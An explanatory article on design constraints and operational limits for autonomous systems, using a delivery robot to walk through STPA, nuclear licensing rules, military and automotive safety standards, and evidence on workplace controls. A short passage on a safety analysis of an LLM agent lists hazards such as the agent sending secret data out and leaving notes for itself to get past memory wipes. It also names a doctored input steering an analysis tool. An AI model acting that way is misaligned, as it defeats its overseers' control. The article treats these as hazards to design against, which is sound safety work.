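# Design constraints and operational limits as safety methods for autonomous systems

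## What is limited, and what makes the limit hold

Design constraints and operational limits are two ways to make an autonomous system safer. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person directing each one, such as a self-driving car, a drone, a factory robot, an aircraft under automatic control or an AI agent working inside a company's software. A design constraint, sometimes called a system-level limit, restricts what the system can do through its hardware, software or permissions, and it applies wherever the system goes. An operational limit, or operational restraint, restricts where, when, under what conditions or for what purposes people use the system, without changing its abilities. Both ideas are much older than AI. For example, a governor that caps the speed of a steam engine is a design constraint, and an order closing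 a bridge to lorries in high wind is an operational limit.

A robot that delivers groceries along pavements might handle kerbs well in daylight but occasionally drive off one at night, because its cameras pick up too little contrast and its software classifies the kerb as flat ground. The company that runs it could fit a sensor that supplies its own light and measures depth directly, or it could keep the robot off the streets after dark.

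Safety engineers would begin by naming the hazard, a state of the system that leads to harm under bad enough conditions. Here the hazard is a robot rolling towards a drop it has not detected, which may do little harm on an empty street but hurts someone if a cyclist is passing. The engineers would then derive a safety constraint, a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard. In this case, the robot must stop short of any edge whose height it has not measured. The constraint does not specify how the company achieves this.

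The new sensor adds an ability. The limit comes from the accompanying software, which halts the robot at every edge the sensor has failed to measure. That rule applies at all hours, in every city where the company operates. The curfew reduces exposure without improving the robot's night vision. Exposure is the amount of operation in conditions where the hazard can arise, counted in kilometres, hours or deliveries.

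Neither remedy removes the danger completely. A robot under a night curfew will still enter unlit underpasses during the day, and the redesigned robot may have mud on its sensor when it reaches a kerb. Engineers call the risk that remains after all the limits are in place the residual risk. If dusk falls when a robot is halfway through a delivery, it also needs a minimal risk condition, a stable, low-risk state to enter when it cannot safely go on, such as standing still against a wall, well away from the road.

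A new sensor might also take months to design and test, whereas the company can announce a curfew within hours. If it announces the curfew after an accident and plans to lift it once the sensor is ready, the curfew is an interim restriction.

### Two separate questions

A limit can act on a system's abilities or on the conditions of its use, and either kind can be enforced by engineering or by procedure. Under engineered enforcement, a mechanism makes breaking the limit impossible, or stops the system when a breach occurs. Under procedural enforcement, the limit holds only if people, or the system itself, follow an instruction.

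The company can enforce the curfew by telling its dispatchers to recall every robot by sunset, or by programming the fleet server to refuse any trip that would end after sunset. Both methods limit exposure equally in principle, but a tired dispatcher can forget, while getting past the server takes a bug or somebody with the right password. The company has the same choice when it limits a robot's abilities. It can delete a kerb-crossing mode from the software, or leave the mode there and forbid staff to switch it on.

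| | Engineered enforcement | Procedural enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on abilities** | The delivery robot's software halts it at any unmeasured edge. A controller caps the speed of a factory robot's arm. An AI agent has no permission to delete files. | Staff must not switch on the delivery robot's kerb-crossing mode. An AI agent has a deletion tool and an instruction never to use it. |
| **Limit on conditions of use** | The fleet server refuses trips after sunset. A geofence keeps a drone out of the airspace around an airport. A car's automated driving function will not engage off the motorway. | Dispatchers must recall robots by sunset. A light aircraft's flight manual forbids flying into known icing. A drone pilot must keep the drone in sight. |

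A geofence is an operational limit with engineered enforcement. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map and stops at the boundary. This restricts where the drone can fly, but not how fast, high or far it can fly within the permitted area. Of all operational limits, the geofence is the one people most often mistake for a design constraint, because it is code inside the machine.

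The reverse case is a staff rule against switching on a feature. The rule targets an ability, but the machine still has that ability, and staff could easily switch it on. The rule is therefore not a design constraint, because that term covers only limits built into the system.

Some limits are hard to classify. A rule that the robot must slow to walking pace outside schools is an operational limit. It restricts speed, which sounds like an ability, but it applies only in certain places, whereas a design constraint holds everywhere. The instruction "never delete files" is procedural, because it works only as long as the AI agent complies, though typing it into the agent's settings can feel like configuration, much like removing a permission.

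Distinguishing what a limit acts on from how it is enforced helps in judging how safe a system is. What the limit acts on determines which situations stay dangerous and how much useful work the company gives up. How it is enforced determines how it is likely to fail, whether through a broken mechanism or through a person or program that does not follow instructions. A manager who is told only that an operational limit is in place does not yet know how hard it is to break.

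AI companies can use both kinds of enforcement. In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that after an incident it can "apply restrictions on model functionalities". Its examples were throttling a model's capabilities and restricting tool use, meaning the model's ability to operate other software. These are limits on the model's abilities, enforced by engineering. OpenAI also mentioned rolling back a model's deployment worldwide. Because the company was describing its own controls in a questionnaire, its answer is fair evidence that they exist but weak evidence of how well they work in an emergency.

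In practice, the work relies on design modifications, procedural updates, operating envelopes and audits. These four tools do not match the four cells one to one.

A design modification changes hardware, software or permissions. It usually produces a design constraint, but it can also enforce an operational limit, as when a change to the fleet server blocks night trips. A procedural update changes what dispatchers, pilots, maintenance crews or the system itself must do, and it can limit either the system's abilities or its conditions of use.

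An operating envelope is the full set of conditions and parameter ranges within which operation is permitted. For the delivery robot, it might combine a minimum light level, a top speed, a maximum slope and a ban on travelling over ice. Writing the envelope sets the operational limits but does not enforce them. For automated functions, the envelope usually starts from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the function is designed to work in, such as road type, weather and speed.

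Audits limit nothing themselves. An auditor who compares the robots' trip logs with the sunset times finds out whether the curfew held.

### Restrictions after AI incidents

Data on what organisations do when an AI system goes wrong show a distinction close to the one between abilities and conditions of use. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,705 news reports from three public collections: 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each report and listed the actions taken after the incident. It found none in 2,803 reports, and a formatting fault lost nine more, which left 6,893 records.

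The researchers started from a list of 23 kinds of mitigation that a group at MIT had drawn from 13 published frameworks. GPT-5-mini grouped the extracted actions in batches, and the researchers compared those groups with the MIT list by hand. The list had no separate entry for switching off a feature, for example. The researchers added nine types to cover such gaps, including "System and Feature Restrictions" and "Usage and Access Limitations".

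System and Feature Restrictions are "technical or product-level actions" that limit, disable or remove a system's capabilities or features, for example by blocking a whole class of queries. Usage and Access Limitations are organisational or operational actions that restrict or pause the use of a system in particular contexts, regions or sectors, for example by halting deployment in one country or confining the system to low-risk work. Both labels are meant for responses to an incident or an identified risk.

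Each definition specifies both what is limited and what makes the limit hold. One covers technical limits on a system's abilities, and the other covers organisational limits on its conditions of use. Technical limits on conditions of use and organisational limits on abilities don't clearly fit either definition. A geofence, for example, is technical but restricts where a system operates. A moratorium on a feature, listed under System and Feature Restrictions, limits an ability but may depend only on a management decision.

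One of Popchanovska and colleagues' examples has the same problem. In 2023, after a data breach exposed users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted the processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI disabled access to ChatGPT in Italy. They class this as a usage and access limitation, which correctly describes what OpenAI restricted, since ChatGPT kept all its abilities and only people in Italy lost the service. But cutting off access in one country is as much a technical act as removing a feature.

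GPT-5-mini labeled each record with up to five of the 32 response types. Restrictions of one kind or the other appear in 19.5 to 25.2 percent of the records, depending on the collection. Legal and regulatory action (33.5 to 44.6 percent) and investigations (30.1 to 42.8 percent) are more common.

For a check on the labels, two people independently labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's choices:

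| | System and Feature Restrictions | Usage and Access Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Records labelled by GPT-5-mini | 50 | 38 |
| Records labelled by annotator 1 | 39 | 36 |
| Records labelled by annotator 2 | 56 | 51 |
| Records labelled by both annotators | 36 | 31 |
| Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The researchers chose the sample so that rare labels would appear often enough to test, so these counts don't show how common each kind of restriction is. They do give some idea of how clear-cut the labels are. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Values around 0.7 are respectable, but the same two people reached 0.91 for interventions by courts and police. It is easier to tell whether a judge acted than whether a company restricted a system or its use. Much of the gap comes from annotator 2, who applied both labels more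 freely.

The instructions to GPT-5-mini and to the annotators listed the names of the 32 types without their definitions. The agreement figures therefore measure how people and a model read the phrase "Usage and Access Limitations", and don't show whether anyone applied the researchers' definition.

When the researchers traced some well-known cases by hand, they found both missing and mistaken restriction labels. The owner of the technology site CNET paused AI-written articles there after factual errors and copied phrasing were discovered. This was clearly a restriction on use, but neither of the two records on the case was labeled as one. A record about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as a murderer did receive the label, but the restriction in that article was Apple's suspension of its news summary tool in Britain.

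News coverage skews the count as well. Lawsuits and regulators' orders make headlines, but a company that quietly withdraws a permission from an AI agent has no reason to tell a reporter, so design constraints are probably undercounted. Journalists also report promises in much the same words as actions, and the labels cover both. The figure of a fifth to a quarter is therefore a rough gauge of how often the public hears of a restriction. Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure whether any of the restrictions reduced harm.

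### An older scheme from nuclear licensing

US nuclear regulation has distinguished between kinds of limit since the 1960s. Every licence to operate a reactor includes technical specifications, which are binding conditions derived from the plant's safety analysis. The governing rule, 10 CFR 50.36, dates from December 1968. Its current text, in eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, sorts the conditions for an operating plant into five categories.

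The first category covers safety limits and the settings that protect them. A safety limit is a bound on an important process variable, such as pressure, that must be respected to keep the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity intact. If the plant exceeds one, the operators must shut the reactor down, report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), find the cause, and wait for the commission's permission before restarting. In an NRC example, a safety analysis assumes that coolant pressure never rises above 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications in the plant's licence set the limit at exactly 1,325.

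The rule also covers the settings of automatic protective devices. The licensee must choose each setting so that the device corrects the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. The rule thus separates the limit from the mechanism that enforces it, and requires a margin between the device's setting and the limit. The delivery robot's equivalent would be to brake early enough to stop before the kerb.

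Another category, limiting conditions for operation, sets the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run. If the plant falls below that level, the operators must shut it down or follow remedial steps set in advance. These operational limits depend on the machine's own state of repair, not on weather or time of day. A similar rule for a robot would keep it in the depot while its depth sensor is faulty.

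The eCFR defines design features as those, such as construction materials and geometric arrangements, that would significantly affect safety if altered. Administrative controls cover organisation, procedures, record-keeping, reporting, and review and audit. The remaining category, surveillance requirements, consists of the tests, calibrations and inspections that check whether equipment is still good enough and the plant is still within its limits. Checking therefore falls partly under surveillance requirements and partly under administrative controls.

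The division has exceptions. The rule lists four criteria for deciding what needs a limiting condition for operation, and one of them covers any "process variable, design feature, or operating restriction" that the accident analysis takes as its starting point. Under that criterion, operators have to keep every such assumption true, whether it concerns how people built the plant or how they run it. That seems a sensible test for autonomous systems as well. If the case for the robot's safety assumes dry pavements, somebody has to make sure the pavements are dry, however the scheme classifies that rule.

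The same split appears in Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for commercial nuclear plants. eCFR's *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* again lists operating limits, limiting conditions, surveillance, design elements and administrative controls separately. It adds a cap on the inventory of radioactive material in the reactor system, which limits how much an accident could release even if other protections fail. It also requires that equipment, "when combined with corresponding programmatic controls and human actions", meet the safety criteria.

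The nuclear scheme carries over less well to limits set in software. A nuclear plant's design features, such as its materials and geometry, stay the same for decades, and the specifications that record them are attached to the operating licence. Much of what limits a delivery robot or an AI agent is software, which its maker can rewrite overnight and send to every unit at once. How long such a design constraint lasts therefore depends on how well the maker controls its own updates.

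## Deriving the constraints from the hazards

The delivery robot must stop short of any edge whose height it has not measured, a safety constraint that came from a known hazard. The company also has to look for hazards nobody has noticed and turn each one into a limit that an engineer can build or a dispatcher can follow. One method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson began developing in 2004 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry it out.

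Older methods mostly deal with parts that break. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work out how each of a machine's components could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson designed STPA to also cover accidents in which every part works. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. The sensors in its legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which was expected, but this was missing from the software requirements. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The robot that rolls off a kerb at night is a similar case, since its cameras and software are working as built.

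### Losses, hazards and safety constraints

Analysts begin with the losses, which are outcomes the system's stakeholders are unwilling to accept. For the robot, these might be injury to people (L1), damage to the robot or other property (L2) and failed deliveries (L3).

Next come the hazards. Each has to describe the whole system, and it has to be something the system can do without. "Camera failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list. "Robot on the pavement" does not belong there either, because a delivery robot has to be on the pavement. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards at most. Three will do here:

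- **H1:** The robot moves towards a drop it has not detected (L1, L2).
- **H2:** The robot comes too close to a person or vehicle while moving (L1, L2).
- **H3:** The robot stands still where it blocks a road (L1, L3).

H3 is easy to overlook, because stopping is the obvious answer to the other two.

The analysts derive the safety constraints by inverting each hazard. H1 becomes the rule about unmeasured edges, H2 becomes a minimum distance from people and vehicles, and H3 becomes a ban on standing in the road. None of these constraints specifies a solution, and Leveson and Thomas warn that specifying one this early can hide a better one. The company can replace a curfew with a depth sensor, or the reverse, without changing the first constraint.

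The handbook calls these conditions "system-level constraints", which is easy to confuse with "system-level limit", the other name for a design constraint. In STPA, the system includes everything its designers and operators have some control over, so it includes the dispatchers and the maintenance crew as well as the robot. A system-level constraint applies to all of them together, and either a design constraint or an operational limit may satisfy it. In Leveson and Thomas's example, nobody can control bad weather, so the hazard is an aircraft that the weather affects badly. Pilots can avoid the storm, or the manufacturer can build an aircraft that withstands it.

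### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person or a program. Each has a process model, its picture of the current situation, and chooses commands on that basis. Suppose the delivery company also employs a remote operator who helps robots that have stopped:

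| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher, through the fleet server | Start a trip, recall the robot | Position, expected arrival time |
| Remote operator | Tell a halted robot to proceed | Live video |
| On-board software | Drive, steer, brake | Camera images, wheel speed |
| Maintenance crew | Release the robot for service | Inspections, fault logs |

The diagram shows which commands are possible, but analysts should not assume that anyone obeys them. Drawing it can immediately reveal a flaw. For example, the remote operator can send a robot over an edge but has only a flat video picture to judge the drop by.

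### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analysts then go through the commands one at a time and ask how each could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities, shown here for the brake command:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake as the robot approaches a drop. | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The software stops the robot in the middle of a clear road crossing. | H3 |
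| Badly timed | The software brakes when the robot is already too close to the edge to stop. | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brake while the robot is standing on a slope above an edge. | H1 |

The same analysis applies to the other controllers. A dispatcher might recall a robot too late, or a remote operator might tell one to proceed when nobody knows how deep the drop is.

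Each entry needs a context, because braking is safe in some conditions and unsafe in others. The context must be the condition that makes the action dangerous. When a dispatcher starts a trip at night, the danger comes from light too dim for the cameras, so a curfew based on "at night" would miss unlit underpasses during the day. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022) lists a missing parameter among the reasons a stated limit may not match the real boundary of safe operation. In one of its examples, procedures allow an aircraft to leave the runway at up to 30 knots, although on ice the crew may lose directional control at 20.

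An entry should stay in the analysis even if existing safeguards address it, because STPA is a worst-case method. For example, the remote operator who would normally notice the problem may be busy with another robot.

Each unsafe command then becomes a constraint on one controller. In teaching slides on the method, Thomas (2019) gives a sentence pattern for each type of unsafe command: the controller shall provide the command in one condition, shall not provide it in another, shall provide it within a set number of seconds of an event, or shall stop providing it within a set number of seconds.

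STPA does not supply the number of seconds, and the handbook's examples list it as "TBD" (to be determined). The figures have to come from physics and testing. A robot moving at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.2 metres. If wet paving halves the deceleration, the distance rises to 1.95 metres. A robot that can detect edges only 1.5 metres ahead would meet the constraint in dry weather but not in rain.

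### Finding the causes

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the brake command could be missing at a drop because the software misclassifies a kerb as flat ground in poor light. Its process model is then wrong, and it has no depth reading to correct the error. Dirt on a lens could have the same effect in full daylight.

Analysts also look for cases in which the controller gives the right command and the hazard arises anyway. The software might command braking in time, but the wheels could slide on wet leaves or the brakes could be worn. The dispatcher might plan a trip for daylight, but it could end in the dark if a customer takes ten minutes to unload the shopping.

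Leveson and Thomas advise against simply listing causes such as "sensor failure", because a list doesn't show how several ordinary conditions combine. For example, a late customer, an early dusk and a flat video picture are each harmless alone but can be hazardous together.

### Eight constraints for the delivery robot

The scenarios suggest whether a change in design, a limit on operation or either could satisfy each constraint.

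| | Constraint | Candidate for | Possible means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software must brake for any edge whose height it has not measured. | Design | A depth sensor, and software that halts the robot when there is no reading |
| 2 | The brake command must come early enough to stop the robot short of the edge, even on wet paving. | Both | A lower built-in top speed, or no trips in rain |
| 3 | The robot must not stop in a road unless something blocks its way. | Both | Software that checks the whole crossing before setting off, or routes without crossings |
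| 4 | The brake must hold until the software gives a new drive command. | Design | A brake that locks when the power is off |
| 5 | The robot must not travel where its sensors cannot tell a kerb from flat paving. | Both | A sensor with its own light, or a curfew and a ban on unlit routes |
| 6 | The dispatcher must recall the robot early enough for it to reach the depot before the light fails. | Operation | Recall times that allow for slow unloading |
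| 7 | The remote operator must not send a halted robot over an unmeasured edge. | Both | No "proceed" command at such edges, or a rule that someone must check on the spot first |
| 8 | The maintenance crew must not release a robot with dirty cameras or worn brakes. | Operation | An inspection before the first trip of the day |

Constraints 1 and 3 can conflict. A robot halfway across a road may come to a trench it has not measured, where constraint 1 requires it to stop and constraint 3 requires it to keep going. Checking the whole crossing before setting off would prevent most of these conflicts. Until the sensors can cover the whole crossing, the company might have to keep its robots off roads.

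Constraint 6, the recall rule, is needed only while the company relies on daylight. If the company fits a sensor that works in the dark, it can drop the rule. Each constraint should stay linked to its hazard and to the unsafe command it is meant to prevent, so that staff can tell later which rules are still needed.

Where either a design constraint or an operational limit would work, engineers usually prefer to change the design, but STPA does not determine which to use. Listing the constraints early helps because, as Leveson and Thomas warn, safety flaws found late in development tend to lead to expensive additions or to procedures that rely on operators to catch the problem.

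### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Two studies by other researchers support a more modest view.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used all three methods, one per system, and wrote down the safety requirements it found.

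| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean "recall" | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Mean share of requirement types covered | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, as was the extra time STPA took. But recall here means the number of requirements found with one method divided by the total from all three. The three means add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the total counts requirements found by more than one method more than once. If so, recall measures only the length of each list, not how many of the important requirements it included. Each method also had only three group reports, all written by beginners. The extra time is evidence against the cost claim, though experienced analysts might be quicker.

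*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on a car system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had not seen the results, used FMEA. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched STPA hazards and eight did not. The paper reports nine hazards found only by STPA, but its matching table shows eleven, because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.

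Each method therefore missed hazards that the other caught, which casts doubt on the claim that STPA finds every hazard. STPA did give a fuller account of causes, particularly delayed or corrupted signals between components. But only one analyst used each method, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The system also involved little human input, and neither analyst found a hazard involving human error, so the study barely tested STPA's ability to find such hazards, which is one of its main claimed advantages.

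A third paper, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways a system's functions can fail. The paper concludes that STPA is the better choice for software-heavy systems. These studies make a reasonable case for using STPA on a robot or an AI agent, preferably alongside an older method, but they compare lists of findings and do not measure whether products designed with STPA have fewer accidents.

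### Three criticisms

FMEA can end with a risk priority number, which Sulaman and colleagues calculated by scoring severity, likelihood and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores, giving results from 1 to 125. STPA produces no probabilities and no such number, so a company with forty constraints and money for ten has no score to help it choose. Leveson and Thomas reply that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before the design exists, and that software and people do not fail at random in the way a valve does. They say teams on real projects often dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely when there were plausible ways for them to happen. They suggest ranking findings by the losses they lead to. This is a good answer during early design, when any probabilities would be invented, but a weaker one after a year of deliveries, when the company has trip logs and can count how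 often its robots meet unmeasured edges. Ranking by loss would also not help much here, since most of the robot's eight constraints protect against injury.

The results also depend on the analyst. Sulaman and colleagues accept that two people with the same information will probably reach different results, whatever the method. The defence of STPA is that its fixed questions and links back to each hazard let a colleague check the work. This defence is stronger for some steps than others. In the same study, identifying unsafe commands was easy because STPA lists four ways a command can be unsafe, but finding causes was hard, and the method gave no explicit help with countermeasures.

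A different set of questions can fill some of the gaps. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, ask how an AI system's output might fail the person receiving it. In their invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers, but the recommendation may change too often to be useful or take too long to understand. An STPA analyst could find both problems, but only in the later search for causes, where there is less guidance.

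Finally, STPA has no clear point at which to stop. Each of the four types of unsafe command can occur in any number of contexts, even if the list of types is "provably complete", as Leveson and Thomas call it. The handbook's lists of causes also often end with "etc." Harel (2026) objects in *STPD* that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations. Harel adds that systems with AI components change after the analysis is finished, so engineers cannot find every constraint at the design stage. The paper proposes that running systems check whether all their parts are working to the same plan, and switch to a safe mode if they are not. It cites a friendly-fire incident near Kandahar in 2001, in which changing a battery reset a GPS unit and replaced the target's coordinates with the unit's own.

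The usual reply is to begin with a coarse model and add detail only where it matters. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that analysts can start with the worst losses and get useful results early. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight, but it suggests that an unfinished analysis can still be useful. Harel's run-time checks would catch some of what the analysis misses, though according to the paper they also complicate it. A team can reasonably stop when new scenarios no longer lead to new constraints, as long as it remembers that there may be scenarios it hasn't thought of.

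### Uses on AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, working as an agent inside an AI company. The agent runs experiments on secret code and can browse the web. One of the 18 hazards is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, so the matching constraint is that it must not send such data out. As with the robot, the company could meet this constraint by changing what the agent can do, such as by cutting off its web access, or by using it only for tasks that involve no secrets.

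Asking the four questions revealed some less obvious problems. The team responsible might shut the agent down too late after an attempted leak. The software that wipes the agent's memory between tasks might not wipe all of it, and the agent might leave notes for itself in stored files. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and observes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method. The paper applies STPA to one published scenario, so it is stronger evidence that the method can be used on such a system than that it beats the alternatives.

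Other researchers use LLMs to do part of the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes giving repetitive work to an LLM, which could reduce the effort and help keep long tables consistent. Using an LLM also creates a new source of error. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore treats an LLM-based hazard analysis tool as the system to be analysed. Its controllers include the LLM, the software that validates the output and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the LLM, a doctored system description that steers the analysis, and a report that the tool emails with unresolved validation errors. The last hazard leads to the constraint that no report may be sent until someone has resolved its errors. The developers could make the tool block sending until then, or rely on the engineer on call to check.

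## Choosing between redesign and restricted use

For four of the delivery robot's eight constraints, the company could either change the robot or restrict its use. To deal with kerbs that the cameras cannot make out, for example, it could fit the new sensor or impose the curfew. Safety engineers generally prefer the sensor, and they have good reasons and some evidence for this. But the company also has to decide what its robots do until the sensor is ready.

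### The order of precedence

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard with the number MIL-STD-882E, lists five kinds of measure "in order of decreasing effectiveness". Engineers move down the list only when the higher measures are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough:

1. Eliminate the hazard by selecting a different design or material.
2. Alter the design so that an accident becomes less likely or less severe.
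3. Add engineered features or devices, which generally interrupt the events leading to an accident.
4. Add devices that warn people of the danger.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability, and they cannot use fifth-step measures such as training, warnings or protective equipment to justify the lowest probability rating, "Eliminated". They should also avoid relying on the fifth step alone for a hazard that could kill or permanently disable someone. A heavy robot falling off a kerb into a cyclist's path could do either, so a curfew that dispatchers have to remember should not be the company's only protection.

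The Department of Defense issued the first change to MIL-STD-882E, its system safety standard, in September 2023. According to AcqNotes' guide, *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, the safety process must also assess hazards from autonomy, AI and unmanned systems.

Workplace safety has a similar list. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, has five levels, which roughly match the military steps:

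| MIL-STD-882E | Nearest NIOSH level | Example for the robot's kerb hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by design | Elimination | Customers collect from lockers, and no robot goes near a kerb |
| Alter the design | Substitution | A lighter, slower robot does less damage if it falls |
| Engineered features or devices | Engineering controls | A depth sensor and software halt the robot at unmeasured edges |
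| Warning devices | No level of its own | An alarm tells the remote operator that the light is too dim |
| Signs, procedures, training, protective equipment | Administrative controls, then personal protective equipment | Dispatchers must recall every robot by sunset |

Neither list has a level for operational limits, so where a curfew ranks depends on what enforces it. If dispatchers have to remember it, it is a procedure and belongs at the bottom. If the fleet server blocks trips after sunset, it works more like an engineered device. If the company gives up its night business and locks the depot at dusk, it has arguably eliminated the hazard for those hours. The lists largely rank ways of enforcing a limit, so the common reading that redesign is better than restriction is only partly right.

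Procedures come last because people have to follow them repeatedly. If a dispatcher remembers the curfew on 95 evenings out of 100, the chance of getting through 30 evenings without a lapse is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. The new sensor also has to keep working, but nobody has to decide each evening to use it. The criteria in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, a study of hospital investigations, follow the same reasoning. Software that blocks a change until a sufficiently senior doctor authorises it counts as a strong measure, and a training course as a weak one.

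The higher measures, elimination and substitution, cost more when they are introduced late. An older edition of *Hierarchy of Controls* notes that they may be simple and inexpensive while a process is still in development, but tend to be the hardest measures to introduce once it is running. A company with 200 robots on the street is already at the later stage.

### Restriction as a remedy in the car industry

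Carmakers use a standard that treats restriction as a more acceptable option. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448), published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2022, covers systems that work as built but are still inadequate for the situation, either because the specification left something out or because the sensors or software perform too poorly. Broken components fall under a different series, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies to mass-produced road vehicles, so it would not bind the delivery company, but the trouble the company's robots have with kerbs at night is the kind of weakness it describes.

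The standard groups the remedies under four headings: system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority, and addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a motorway driving function might fail to detect lane markings when the sun is low. The carmaker could modify the system by fitting a better camera, or restrict the function by blocking it when the sun is low and straight ahead. It could also have the car return control to the driver in good time. If drivers are likely to doze off while the function is running, the carmaker could add a camera that checks they are awake.

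All four count as "functional modifications". Developers also set acceptance criteria for the residual risk and later evaluate that risk in known and unknown scenarios. Whether a restriction is acceptable therefore depends more on how much risk it leaves than on its rank on a list. ISO has marked the standard for revision since October 2025.

Restriction suits weaknesses of this sort because they cause trouble only under what ISO calls triggering conditions, such as low sun or dim light. If the maker can identify the condition and keep the system out of it, the danger from that weakness is gone. Restriction helps less with a wire that might snap at any moment. Keeping the robot in at night would reduce the hours in which the wire could snap, but each remaining hour would be just as dangerous.

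### Evidence from workplaces

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures, found through searches that ended in July 2015. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change without randomising them, and 54 tracked injuries over time. The reviewers rated only about a third of the studies as high quality.

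Most of the results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference to the odds of injury, and 0.5 means it halved them.

| Measure | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Passive engineering controls, several controlled studies combined | 0.31 (0.24–0.42) |
| Safety teaching, three controlled studies combined | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Workplace inspections, short-term effect, one study | 0.86 (0.77–0.95) |
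| Tree-cutting machines in place of chainsaws, West Virginia | 0.27 (0.14–0.52) |
| Training and site visits for logging companies, West Virginia | 1.00 (0.44–2.27) |
| Driver training at a Swedish telephone company | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |

A passive control works without the worker having to decide to use it. The two logging results give the clearest comparison because they come from the same industry in the same state. Replacing the chainsaw cut the odds of injury by almost three-quarters, while eight hours of training for company representatives, with site visits and incentives, had no detectable effect.

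Safety needles also seem to prevent more injuries when hospitals remove the older devices. In two studies, hospitals trained staff to use the new devices and then took the old ones away. Needlestick injuries fell by 80 percent in one and 51 percent in the other. A Texas hospital introduced safety syringes but left the older devices within reach, and its injuries fell by 22 percent. The hospitals differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due only to the old devices remaining available. Still, the results suggest that a company adding a safer navigation mode should delete the old one.

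Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls work better than other approaches, and work best when they do not depend on a worker's choice. The second claim has weaker support than the first. In the studies that tracked injuries over time, active controls, which workers had to choose to use, did no worse than passive ones, with combined odds ratios of 0.55 and 0.58 respectively. The estimate for active controls is less certain, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.01.

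Other results do not follow the ranking. The Swedish telephone company's driver training worked, but so did its group discussions about road safety, with an odds ratio of 0.53. A randomised trial on needle injuries gave one group safety needles (odds ratio 0.72) and another a one-hour group discussion (0.45). Both intervals were wide enough to include no effect, so the trial does not show that discussion works better than equipment, but it does not support the ranking either.

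Part of the advantage of engineering may also come from which injuries researchers count. An engineered control usually targets one hazard, while training often aims to reduce every kind of injury, which is harder. In a study of redesigned containers for used needles, the odds ratio was 0.18 for injuries involving the containers and 0.85 for all needle and blade injuries, so the redesign looks much less effective by the broader measure.

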